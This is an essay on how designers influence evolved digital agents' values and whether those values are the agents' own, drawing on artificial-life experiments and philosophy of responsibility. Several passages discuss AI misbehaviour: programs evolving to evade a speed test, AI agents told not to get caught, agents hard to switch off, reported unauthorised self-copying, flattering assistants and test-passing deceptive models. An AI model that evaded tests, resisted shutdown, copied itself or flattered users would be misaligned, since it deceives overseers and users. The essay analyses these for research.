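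The answer also depends on how precisely researchers define an outcome. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, report that repeatable outcomes are common in laboratory replays when defined broadly, for example by which genes change rather than by exact mutations. They also report that history seems to matter more as lineages diverge. Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, found that both recent and distant history affected fitness, but only recent history produced predictable patterns.

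### Measuring influence on values

To adapt the method to values, researchers could compare designers instead of ancestors. Suppose four teams each build a world for evolving agents and run it four times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of chance events. At the end, the researchers give typical agents from each run 20 meals and count how many the agents give to strangers.

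| Team | Meals given away in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 6 |
| B | 8, 10, 10, 12 | 10 |
| C | 8, 10, 10, 12 | 10 |
| D | 12, 14, 14, 16 | 14 |

The overall average is 10. The team averages differ from it by −4, 0, 0 and 4, and the average of the squares of these differences is 8. This is the variance between teams. Within each team, the runs differ from the team's average by −2, 0, 0 and 2, so the variance within teams is 2. The share that traces to the team is

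variance between teams / total variance = 8 / (8 + 2) = 80 percent

The other 20 percent traces to the random seed. That is luck, not the agents' own share.

With so few runs, team averages would differ slightly by luck even if every team had built the same world. In a real study, researchers would have to correct for this, as Bundy and colleagues do by counting as history only the variation beyond what chance explains. They also take the square roots of the variances to compare them with the average change. In the example, the square roots are about 2.8 and 1.4, so the team's contribution looks twice as large as chance's instead of four times. Researchers should therefore state which scale they use.

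The measure shows that the teams matter but not which of their decisions do. To find out, the researchers could put team D's first organisms into team A's world. If their descendants gave away about 6 meals, like team A's agents, the world would seem to matter more than the starting organisms. If they gave away about 14, the organisms would seem to matter more.

The researchers also have to include every run. If each team reported only its two middle runs, the variance within teams would fall to zero and the team's share would rise to 100 percent. Teams could prevent this by agreeing in advance when to stop a run and by reporting all their runs.

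### What the measure misses

The designer's share, like counterfactual independence, depends on the set of designs compared, so the figure of 80 percent applies only to these four teams. With only teams B and C, the share would have been zero, and with only A and D it would have been about 89 percent.

Averages can also hide an effect. If one team's agents always gave away 10 meals, and another's gave away either none or 20 with equal probability, both teams would average 10. The measure would put the teams' share at zero, even though P(v | d) was quite different between them.

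A related problem is that a random choice of worlds can make the designer's measured share very small even when the designer can change the odds considerably. Suppose one team uses the program for side lengths, another uses the program for areas, and sharing again evolves only in the larger worlds. If we score a run as 1 when its agents share and 0 when they don't, only about 4 percent of the variance lies between the teams. Nearly all the rest depends on which world the lottery picked. Yet changing from the first program to the second raises the chance of sharing from 50 to about 70 percent.

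Researchers also have to decide in advance which values to measure. Counting meals, for example, would miss a new value unrelated to food. David Ackley made a similar objection to common measures of evolutionary activity at the workshop that Taylor and colleagues describe. These measures require researchers to name the components of interest beforehand, so they can miss new kinds of individual that emerge later.

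The measure's most serious omission is the effect of any assumption that all the teams share, even one that changes what the agents value in every run. Suppose every team lets agents recognise each other, and that agents in every run would give away 4 fewer meals without this ability. The team averages without it would be 2, 6, 6 and 10 instead of 6, 10, 10 and 14, but the variances would still be 8 and 2, and the measured share would still be 80 percent.

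This limits what the method could tell us about Helmreich's claim. If researchers with similar backgrounds build the same cultural assumptions into their worlds, replacing one researcher with another will make little difference, so the measured influence will be small. The same is true of any habits that all the teams' agents inherit from one language model. Comparing teams with very different backgrounds and models would reveal some of these assumptions. Researchers could also have every team change one shared feature, such as the ability to recognise others, and compare the averages before and after, but only for features they have thought to question.

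## Losing control without losing influence

Suppose all four teams in the meal-sharing example had wanted agents that gave away all 20 meals. No run produced agents that gave away more than 16, so every team would have missed its goal. Yet differences between teams accounted for 80 percent of the variance in meals given away, so the teams' decisions still strongly affected how generous their agents became.

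The best-known surprises in digital evolution suggest that a designer still influences an agent even when it does something the designer neither wanted nor foresaw.

### Three surprises and their causes

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures.

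Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but also some tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now evolved a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which lifted the foot high. Their scores were nearly ten times better, but they still did not jump. Both results follow from the point Krcah chose to measure, because a tall body has a high centre of gravity even when it stands still but must turn over to raise its lowest block.

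In the second case, Kai Olav Ellefsen and two colleagues wanted neural networks that could learn which foods were poisonous. They changed which foods were poisonous at random in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answer in. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored what the food looked like. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating after it met poison and refusing after it met food. This strategy stopped working when they randomised the order.

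In the third case, Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, without letting them become faster at copying. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

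Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

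In each case, a specific decision by the designer explains the unwanted result. The designers of the second and third experiments regained control by changing that decision, so they had not lost control in the strict sense of having no workable design within reach.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that good models of evolution "do not blindly reflect the desires and biases of their creators". They are right about desires, since Krcah did not want toppling poles, but less clearly right about biases, if these include unnoticed habits such as always alternating food and poison. We also can't tell from the collection how often such surprises happen, because the organisers picked the best stories from 90 submissions.

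### Will competition make AI selfish?

Krcah, Ellefsen and Ofria could stop a run, look for the mistake and start again. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the makers of advanced AI may not be able to, because they are competing with each other. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, whatever their makers want.

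Hendrycks supports the first premise with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems seem likely to meet all three, since developers adapt them to different purposes, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

Competition between companies could make AI agents selfish. For example, one company might tell its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they do better whenever a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed. Other companies then copy the more profitable agents. Agents that are awkward to switch off also tend to last longer. A single careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete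 its own.

Hendrycks doubts that the usual routes to altruism would protect people. Reciprocity would make AI systems help humans only while humans had something to offer. Kin selection would make them favour other AI systems, with which they have much more in common.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. The conditions do not specify what does the selecting, so selfishness does not follow from them alone. They think Hendrycks needs the narrower premise that selection will be blind, as it is when no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce.

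Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition between companies amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. The comparison is only partly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, AI has far more uses than an aeroplane and engineers understand much less about how AI works. They also warn that a bred system need not be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

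The two sides also use "selfish" differently. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system has any selfish intent. Boudry and Friederich reserve it for agents that have their own survival, and perhaps reproduction, among their unconditional goals. An addictive chatbot could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense without valuing its own survival, so evidence that selection favours such chatbots would support his claim about behaviour without showing that they are selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

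### Who decides which systems leave copies

The dispute depends mainly on who or what decides which AI systems get copied. If people decide and know what they are selecting for, they can select against selfishness. If the systems copy themselves and compete for computing power, selection will favour whatever traits help them do so. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the second situation would be very dangerous.

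It can be hard to tell which situation a system is in. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite their own code. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classes this as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. Tierra had no breeder, but Tom Ray still wrote the rules by which its programs competed.

Boudry and Friederich recount Charles Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which people deliberately breed for a trait, and unconscious selection, in which they change a breed merely by favouring certain animals. Unconscious selection is a middle case, as when villagers threw scraps to some dogs and chased off others.

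The same could happen with AI. Suppose a company offers two assistants in equal numbers. One flatters its users, and 80 percent of them renew each month. The other is candid, and 60 percent renew. If the company divides its computers between the assistants each month in proportion to renewals, the flatterer's share rises from 50 to about 95 percent in ten months. No customer asked for more flattery, and the company may not have noticed the change, but its rule for dividing the computers caused it. A rule based on how often the advice proved right could have favoured the candid assistant.

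Unconscious selection shows that human control over copying is not enough to produce the values people want, so Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding is less reassuring. But it also shows that a lack of planning doesn't make selection favour a drive to survive. Customers select for whatever pleases them, which may be flattery, speed or a nice voice.

Boudry makes a similar point about systems that many people can copy and modify. Thousands of farmers with different tastes produced the old varieties of crops and dogs, often unconsciously, and Boudry thinks such variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish. That seems right if the selectors want different things, but having many selectors offers little protection if nearly all of them reward the same thing, such as holding a user's attention.

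The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under absolute, central human control, according to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They answer Boudry's criticism in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), arguing that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Breeders can only judge a complex system by what it does in tests, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They do not attribute this copying to evolution, but it could allow evolution to begin outside human control.

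Attempts to regain control would then shape the systems too. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. Ofria's programs evolved in much the same way. The test for fast copiers favoured programs that hid their speed, so the trait that let them evade the test depended on the test itself.

Earlier breeding could also keep influencing an AI system after it escapes. One reader of Boudry's essay commented that dogs living wild still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because people bred their ancestors. An AI system bred for obedience might likewise stay partly obedient. That influence could fade if the system's new surroundings rewarded something else, as the effects of history sometimes faded in Avida.

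### When the selector can see only a test

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) examines what happens when people select AI models by testing whether the models behave as intended. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a signal (how good it looks in the test) and a true value (how much good it does in the world). Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

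Suppose that every question activates all of a model's beliefs equally. The model's score is then its average signal, while its value to the world is the sum of its true values:

| Model | Signals | Test score | True values | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.8 and 0.5 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 1.3 |

Model B does more good, but model A scores higher on the test. A model's chance of leaving a copy is proportional to e^(β × score), where β is the strength of selection. Model A is about 1.35 times as likely as model B to leave a copy if β is 1, and about 90 times as likely if β is 15.

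The quality of the test depends on ρ, the correlation between signal and true value. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs, meaning harmful ones that look good on the test, is 25 percent when the test carries no information about true value (ρ = 0), about 10 percent when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. With an uninformative test, selection raised the share to about 35 percent on average, because it removed many beliefs that looked bad and kept harmful ones that looked good. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained. The strength of selection had little effect on the final share.

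In a more complex version, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive group. When the deceptive group supplied 10 percent of the initial beliefs, about 32 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive. This comparison probably exaggerates the increase, because the 10 percent includes only beliefs from the deceptive group, while the 32 percent includes any belief with a positive signal and a negative true value, and some of those may come from the neutral group.

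Eicher then let mutation replace some of the beliefs that models inherited. Under strong selection, this raised the average test score from about 0.70 to 0.96. But the average true value, which the test scores did not reveal, was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

Eicher also tried to improve the results. When evaluators got better over time at recognising true value, the share of deceptive beliefs fell, but so did the test scores. Adding only new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Only a combination of better evaluators, changing questions and mutation raised true value and reduced deceptive beliefs while keeping scores about the same. Eicher did not test these measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

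The simulation contains no real AI models, and true value never directly affects which models leave copies. In reality, a model that did obvious harm would probably lose customers, or its developer would retrain it. The results still illustrate influence without control. The evaluators could end up with models they did not want, but the share of deceptive beliefs ranged from about 35 percent to zero depending on how well their test tracked true value.

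### Open-ended systems are harder to steer

Eicher's evaluators had a test for the values they wanted, but an open-ended system may have none. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, an early paper on this problem, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. The search can reward something other than what the designer wants, as it did for Krcah, and the agents can pursue something other than what the search rewards, as when evolved rewards differ from fitness.

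In ordinary training, a designer usually tries to express the goal directly as a score. The rules of an open-ended search are more like a guess about which conditions will produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. A regulator who taxes sugar cannot determine what each company will sell instead, but the tax still affects what they sell.

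They expect a trade-off between creativity and control, and the evidence they cite from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in for. The difference may be partly that the fox breeders could choose the parents of every generation, while the people who released the toads could choose only the first ones. Their decision to release the toads still had an enormous effect on Australian wildlife.

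In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and infer from its novelty condition that such systems are bound to be unpredictable. For example, if a system keeps making scientific discoveries, its designers may be unable to foresee that one of them will be a recipe for a dangerous virus.

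This argument shows less than it may seem to. The definition also requires learnability, so an observer who keeps watching should get better at predicting. And people can predict whether a product is safe without predicting its details. Nobody can predict every move of a chess game, but a program that checks the moves can guarantee that they are legal. It is much harder to guarantee that an AI agent's actions are safe, because no one can write down a complete list of safe actions, and a stricter list may exclude some of the discoveries that people want.

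Sheth and colleagues see further difficulties with control. Instructions and safety tests that suited an early agent may no longer suit a later one with new abilities. Agents that are harmless alone can also do harm together if competition pushes them to. Small changes may cascade. For example, a slightly different obstacle could let a different agent survive, which would change the next generation of obstacles and the agents that learn to cross them.

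These cascades make it hard to trace a result to one decision. If researchers change a single setting and repeat the run, the effects of that change soon mix with those of many random events. The change still influences the results, and comparing many runs could reveal its effect.

### What a surprise is evidence of

Control and influence can come apart completely. Suppose a designer wants agents that share and can build only two worlds, which produce these results:

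| World | Runs with sharers | Runs with hoarders | Runs with fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 percent | 90 percent | 5 percent |
| B | 5 percent | 5 percent | 90 percent |

The designer's control over sharing is the highest value of P(sharing | d) the designer can achieve, which is only 5 percent. The designer still has a great deal of influence, because the choice of world usually decides whether the agents hoard or fight.

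Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure control. Researchers would train a program to choose the rules of an open-ended search so that the search produces agents matching an exact description. If the program succeeded for many different descriptions, the search would be easy to steer, at least for someone who could describe the goal exactly. If it kept failing, control would probably be weak, but researchers could still find strong influence by recording which rules produced which agents.

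Surprise depends on the designer's forecast. Lehman and colleagues define it as a significant difference between what experimenters expect and what they observe. If the designer expected world A to produce sharers and it produces hoarders, the result is a surprise. Repeated surprises are evidence of lost control, because a designer who can't predict what a design will produce will struggle to choose the right design. But they aren't evidence of what world B would have produced, and counterfactual independence depends on comparing the two worlds.

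A result can depend on the designer's choices even if nobody could have foreseen it. Lehman and colleagues note that the only way to learn the outcome of many computer programs is to run them, but that outcome still depends on the code.

When a designer changes something and unexpectedly gets the same result, the surprise can come with evidence that the result does not depend on what was changed. Ofria's programs kept getting faster after the test inputs became random, so their improvement did not depend on which of those two tests he used. It did depend on the absence of a check along the lineage, and it ended when he added one. The evidence for even this limited independence comes from comparing the two tests, and the comparison would have been just as informative if Ofria had predicted the result.

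## Whether evolved values are the agent's own

An agent's values can be its own even if a designer influenced them, just as a daughter's honesty can be her own even if her strict parents taught it to her. Gudmunsen argues that ordinary design rules out this kind of ownership in artificial agents, but that evolution in an open-ended world could make it possible.

### The argument in four premises

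Engineers call a car autonomous if nobody has to steer it. Philosophers usually mean something more demanding, which is that an autonomous agent governs itself. A driverless car chooses neither its destination nor the rules it drives by, so it is not autonomous in the philosophical sense. Gudmunsen's argument that evolved agents could be has four premises:

1. An agent is not autonomous if another agent's action is the causal source of most of what it does.
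2. When someone designs an agent in the ordinary way, the designer's action is that source.
3. In a rich enough open-ended world, evolution has a stronger causal relation to what the organisms do than the designer has.
4. The designer can automate the choices that remain or leave them to chance.

If all four are true, organisms that evolve in such a world can be autonomous, provided they also meet the other requirements for autonomy, such as being able to respond to reasons.

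Gudmunsen's argument is about actions, but we can extend it to values by saying that a value is not an agent's own if its causal source is another agent's action. The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent.

### People made to order

Thought experiments support the first premise. In one by Alfred Mele, Ann works hard at philosophy and her colleague Beth does not. Their dean hires scientists who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann, along with Ann's tendency to approve of them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it just as much. Many philosophers think Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds now match. If they are right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

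Unlike Beth, an evolved organism never had earlier values to override. Mele's zygote case is closer to design. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years and knows enough to work out how to bring it about. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, which grows into a rational and self-controlled man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks the matter over and decides to do what Diana planned. In the version Gudmunsen uses, she has planned everything Ernie will ever do.

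In the second of Derk Pereboom's four cases, the designers have more ordinary powers. They are neuroscientists who program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly. Plum can respond to moral reasons and has no irresistible urges, but in the situation he meets as an adult, his selfish reasoning leads him to kill someone. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not morally responsible. He thinks it makes no difference whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the killing.

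### Philosophers who reject the first premise

Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson deny that an agent's history matters to responsibility. Frankfurt holds that people are responsible for their actions to the extent that they identify with what moves them, however they came to do so. Watson sees no relevant difference between a designer who determines what someone does and a natural world that does the same. On their view, Ernie can be fully responsible.

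If Frankfurt and Watson are right, evolved agents can own their values, but so can an agent with the same mind that a programmer wrote line by line. Evolution might also not be enough to make values an agent's own, because on Frankfurt's account an agent needs desires about its own desires, like a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Bailey's Ents had an evolved coefficient for coins but no attitude towards that coefficient, so they would not own their indifference to coins in Frankfurt's sense.

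John Martin Fischer takes a middle position. He thinks an agent is responsible only if the mechanism that produces its actions is its own. Rewiring an adult installs a foreign mechanism, but an agent designed from the beginning has never had any other. Fischer therefore thinks Plum is not responsible in the first case, where neuroscientists manipulate him directly as an adult, but is responsible in the second. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he calls the second an "initial design case" because the intentional influence occurs only at the start of Plum's life.

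Fischer also argues that a creator's distant intentions are irrelevant. Suppose Diana assembles the same egg by accident, with no plan for Ernie. Fischer cannot see at all why an agent's mere involvement should then affect whether Ernie is responsible.

Gudmunsen agrees with Fischer that intentions are irrelevant, but concludes that even an unintended influence can take away an agent's autonomy. Suppose Diana puts the egg in a woman called Mary, foreseeing but not intending that this will give Mary a new value, which Mary will act on twenty years later. Gudmunsen thinks Diana has still manipulated Mary. Fischer, by contrast, concludes that the agent remains responsible even when its creator acted deliberately.

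Gudmunsen's conclusion creates a difficulty for open-ended evolution. If unintended effects count, the designer's lack of a goal for the agents doesn't show that their values are their own. A designer who halves the damage from attacks just to keep the population alive could still be the causal source of the agents' peacefulness.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä accept something close to the first premise. They argue that robots cannot be morally responsible, whatever their abilities, because other agents gave them their character. In their view, autonomous agents must act on authentic goals and values, and engineered ones are not authentic. The usual objection is that people also get their characters from outside themselves, through genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that autonomy is compatible with determinism. As Gudmunsen points out, this does not answer the objection, because Frankfurt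 and Fischer also think the two are compatible and still hold that a designed agent can be responsible.

Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need to identify a difference between what a designer does to a robot and what nature and parents do to a child. Gudmunsen's first premise is an attempt to supply one. In a later paper, *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories limit their design much more tightly than others. Evolution matters most under theories where the designer's causal role affects responsibility.

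### Finding the causal source

The causal source of an action is the variable with the strongest and most reliable causal relation to it. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed this idea in 2017, using an interventionist account of causation. On that account, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. Many things cause an action in this sense, so Deery and Nahmias need a way to rank them. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, divide their test into two parts:

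- **Reliability.** While the circumstances stay the same, how wide a range of changes to the cause would predict what happens to the effect?
- **Stability.** How well does the connection hold when the circumstances change?

Deery and Nahmias apply the test to another version of Diana's story. Manny finds a wallet containing $500, thinks about returning it, and keeps the money, as Diana designed him to do. His double, Danny, lives the same life and makes the same choice, but his parents conceived him in the usual way. A police officer could appear and stop either man from acting on his decision. But Diana would have foreseen the officer and planned accordingly, so her decision predicts the theft in more circumstances than Manny's does. By this test, she is the causal source of Manny's theft, while Danny is the causal source of his own.

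Diana has this position because of her foresight, which no real designer has. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that perfect prediction would be impossible in a world with laws of nature like ours, even if determinism were true. Tierney and Glick report that Deery and Nahmias would accept that Manny may be responsible for the theft if Diana could not ensure that it happened.

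This gives Gudmunsen some support, because the designer of an open-ended world usually cannot foresee what will evolve, let alone ensure it. But the support comes from the designer's ignorance, not from evolution. Engineers who train a neural network in the ordinary way often cannot predict what it will do either, and Gudmunsen denies that such systems are autonomous.

### The pothole and the assassin

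Tierney and Glick object that the strongest cause may have nothing to do with responsibility. A distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, and the crash would not have happened if either the distraction or the pothole had been absent. The pothole might predict the crash in a wider range of circumstances than the distraction does. The pothole would then be the causal source, and the driver would not be responsible, which seems plainly wrong.

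Gudmunsen shares this intuition and so restricts the test to agents. An agent lacks autonomy over an action only if another agent's action is the causal source of that action. Potholes, lightning and natural selection can be causal sources without taking away anyone's autonomy. Suppose a natural electrical field, rather than a team of scientists, gives Beth the same values as Ann. Mele thinks Beth would still lose her autonomy, but Gudmunsen accepts the odd consequence that she would keep it.

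The restriction does not deal with another of Tierney and Glick's examples, in which a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because it settles the method, day and time of the murder, while the boss decides little more than whether to hire an assassin and which one. But the boss's decision is the more stable cause. The assassin will do the job even in the rain or with a cold because the boss is paying, and if the attempt fails, the boss can hire someone else.

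If stability matters more, the boss is the causal source of the murder, and Gudmunsen's principle implies that the assassin, a willing professional, is not responsible for it. If reliability matters more, the assassin is responsible, but the test can no longer distinguish Manny from Diana, because their decisions predict the theft equally reliably.

An evolved agent can be in the assassin's position. Suppose a population evolves to share food because the designer lets agents recognise each other. When one agent shares a meal, its own decision determines who gets the food and how much, so the decision is the more reliable cause. The designer's setting is the more stable cause, because sharing would continue even if a sibling replaced this agent or the weather changed.

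Tierney and Glick also consider letting causal sourcehood come in degrees. The boss and the assassin could then both be sources, and so could the designer and the evolved agent. That seems a sensible description of evolved agents, but it would weaken Gudmunsen's contrast between evolved agents and ordinarily designed ones. An ordinary AI system that weighs its options before acting would also be a causal source of its actions to some degree.

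### Why Avida's organisms do not qualify

Gudmunsen thinks no existing artificial organism is autonomous, and uses Avida to explain why. In the experiments on altruism, the researchers chose the environment and the instructions that mutation could add. They also left out anything that might have kept the population from settling into a state that answered their question. In another experiment, programs evolved to perform a logical operation called EQU after the researchers set them a series of challenges. Once they had met these challenges, the programs could become more efficient but could not move on to different tasks. Gudmunsen concludes that these programs were no more autonomous than a machine-learning system whose makers define success.

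Gudmunsen thinks a world would need two features to do better:

- **Environmental complexity.** The world should offer many ways to live, and its conditions should keep changing so that no population settles down for long. Gudmunsen suggests weather, moving land, and a mixture of sea and dry ground.
- **Physical complexity.** The organisms should consist of something like cells, which obey a simple physics. Mutation could then build an eye or a brain from small changes, without anyone having put it on a list.

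The second feature would remove a constraint, because a designer who doesn't list the possible abilities can't exclude one by leaving it off the list. A larger range of possible organisms would plausibly also leave more to mutation and accident.

However, a richer world also has more rules, and each can affect what the organisms value. Gudmunsen expects a world with warm and cold regions to produce one species suited to warmth and another suited to cold. A designer who adds a cold region is therefore likely to get some organisms that seek the cold. The third premise requires the designer's overall influence to become weaker than evolution's as the world becomes richer. That may happen, but Gudmunsen does not measure it, and none of the experiments on evolved agents has tested it.

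Gudmunsen also judges built and evolved agents by different standards. He thinks a designer whose only aim was to build a free agent would fail, because the designer would still have to choose the agent's body and abilities. If the agent can't fly, for example, that results from the designer's actions. But an evolved organism can't fly either if the designer creates a world without air. If such limits undermine the built agent's autonomy, they should undermine the evolved agent's too.

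### Evolution and the designer can be the same cause

Evolution and the designer are often parts of one process, and in those cases a stronger influence from one does not make the other matter less, contrary to the third premise. Suppose an engineer digs a ditch from a river to a field of beans. Gravity moves the water, but the ditch determines that it reaches the beans and not the barley next door. It would be odd to say that the engineer had little to do with watering the beans because gravity was the stronger cause.

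The village dogs show the same thing in a case of real selection. Gudmunsen says that animals are normally autonomous because evolved drives cause most of their actions, but also suggests that people designed dogs by breeding them. Both descriptions fit the village dogs, so saying that evolution made them gentle does not rule out that the villagers did.

It is also unclear how to compare evolution's influence with the designer's. An interventionist would have to change one and hold the other fixed. The comparison of teams in the meal-sharing example separates the design's influence only from chance. Selection operates in all these runs, so the comparison does not measure how strong evolution is as a separate cause.

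### What chance can protect

The fourth premise is that the designer can leave the remaining choices to chance. Musiał and Herdova, two philosophers whom Gudmunsen cites, also think that random influences leave an agent's autonomy intact. Musiał suggests that designers could make artificial people without manipulating them if the designers picked those people's desires at random.

Gudmunsen thinks that picking an agent's desires at random from a list would not make them its own, because the designer wrote the list. Suppose the list contains curiosity, loyalty, thrift and playfulness, and the program picks thrift. The agent is thrifty instead of loyal by chance, but it is not cruel because the designer left cruelty off the list. If a program invented the desires at random, the designer would have less influence, but Gudmunsen suspects that the result would not be a coherent agent.

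Evolution might supply the missing coherence, because organisms with badly matched desires tend to die out. But choosing worlds by lottery is in effect a longer and more complex version of Musiał's list, so it may weaken the designer's influence without removing it.

A value chosen by chance is also still imposed. The kidnapper's wheel determines which religion the captive ends up with, but the kidnapper is still the reason the captive has one drilled into them at all.

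### The problem of grain

We can trace thrift or the captive's religion to either of two causes, depending on how finely we describe what we are explaining. The same problem affects every evolved value.

Suppose a designer can switch on the agents' ability to recognise each other. Populations that share food emerge in 95 percent of runs with the setting on and 5 percent with it off. Agents from sharing populations give their meal away in 60 percent of meetings, compared with 2 percent for agents from other populations. The sharers give food away 98 percent of the time when they judge the other agent to be hungrier than they are, and 3 percent of the time otherwise.

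We can use the change in probability as a rough measure of each cause's strength. The table shows the effect of changing the agent's judgement and of changing the setting.

| What changes | Chance of sharing at one meal | Chance that the population evolves sharing |
|---|---|---|
| A sharer's judgement that its companion is hungrier | 98 percent with it, 3 percent without | No effect |
| The designer's setting | 57 percent when on, 5 percent when off | 95 percent when on, 5 percent when off |

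The agent's judgement makes a difference of 95 percentage points to whether it shares a particular meal, compared with about 52 for the designer's setting, so the agent is the stronger cause of its sharing that meal. But its judgement at one meal cannot explain why its kind shares at all, whereas the designer's setting makes a difference of 90 points to that.

Gudmunsen needs a test that Avida's organisms fail and organisms in a richer world pass. If the test is applied to single actions, organisms in the richer world would often pass, but so would many ordinary programs. A chess program moves its knight because of how it evaluates the position, and its programmers may not have foreseen the move. If the test is applied to whole dispositions, Avida's altruists fail, because the researchers' choice of instructions determined whom they helped. But agents in a richer world would fail too if their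 dispositions depended as strongly on its rules, so Gudmunsen has to show that the designer has much less influence on dispositions in rich worlds.

The two descriptions suit different questions. To decide whether an agent is responsible for one action, it makes sense to ask whether its own judgement made the difference. A value is a lasting disposition that shows up in many actions, so asking where it came from means asking why the agent has it at all. In the example, the agent has it mainly because of the designer's setting. The designer can therefore be the causal source of an agent's values even if the agent is the causal source of nearly everything it does.

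### Upbringing and natural environments

People are also shaped by outside causes. A woman who grew up in Lisbon speaks Portuguese because of the people around her, but what she says this morning depends mostly on her. She likes sugar and salt because of conditions her distant ancestors faced. If a value with a strong outside cause could not be her own, she would have very few values of her own.

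Gudmunsen offers two reasons why people are still autonomous. First, other people cause only some of what a person does, such as certain habits and tastes. Someone indoctrinated from birth by their parents or a cult would probably not be autonomous in many of their actions, but after an ordinary upbringing, enough of a person's actions have other causes. Second, people have evolved drives that protect them from manipulation, because a manipulator has to be a stronger cause of their actions than both their reasoning and these drives. Most artificial agents lack this protection.

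The first reason has an implausible implication. If the strict parents are the main cause of their daughter's honesty, Gudmunsen has to say that she is not autonomous when she tells the truth. She may do so dozens of times a day, so her honesty could even count heavily against her autonomy in general. Most people would call her autonomous if she had thought about honesty and decided to stay honest.

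The second reason applies to evolved agents only if their drives came from somewhere other than the designer. A human manipulator did not choose people's fear of pain or love of their children. In a simulated world, the designer's rules help determine which drives evolve, so those drives may offer agents little protection against the designer. They could still protect the agents from someone else who tried to manipulate them later.

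Gudmunsen also points out that parents who decide to have a child are not the causal source of the child's genes or later actions. Their decision was necessary for what the child does, but it does not predict any particular action. The same is true of a designer who only starts a run, but a designer who sets how much damage an attack does is more like parents who raise a child to be gentle.

The natural environment is harder to compare, because no agent designed it. Suppose the same gentle creatures evolve in two worlds with the same rules, but a designer chose the rules in one world and they arose by accident in the other. If the rules are the strongest cause of the gentleness, Gudmunsen's principle implies that only the creatures in the accidental world own their gentleness, even though the creatures in both worlds are identical.

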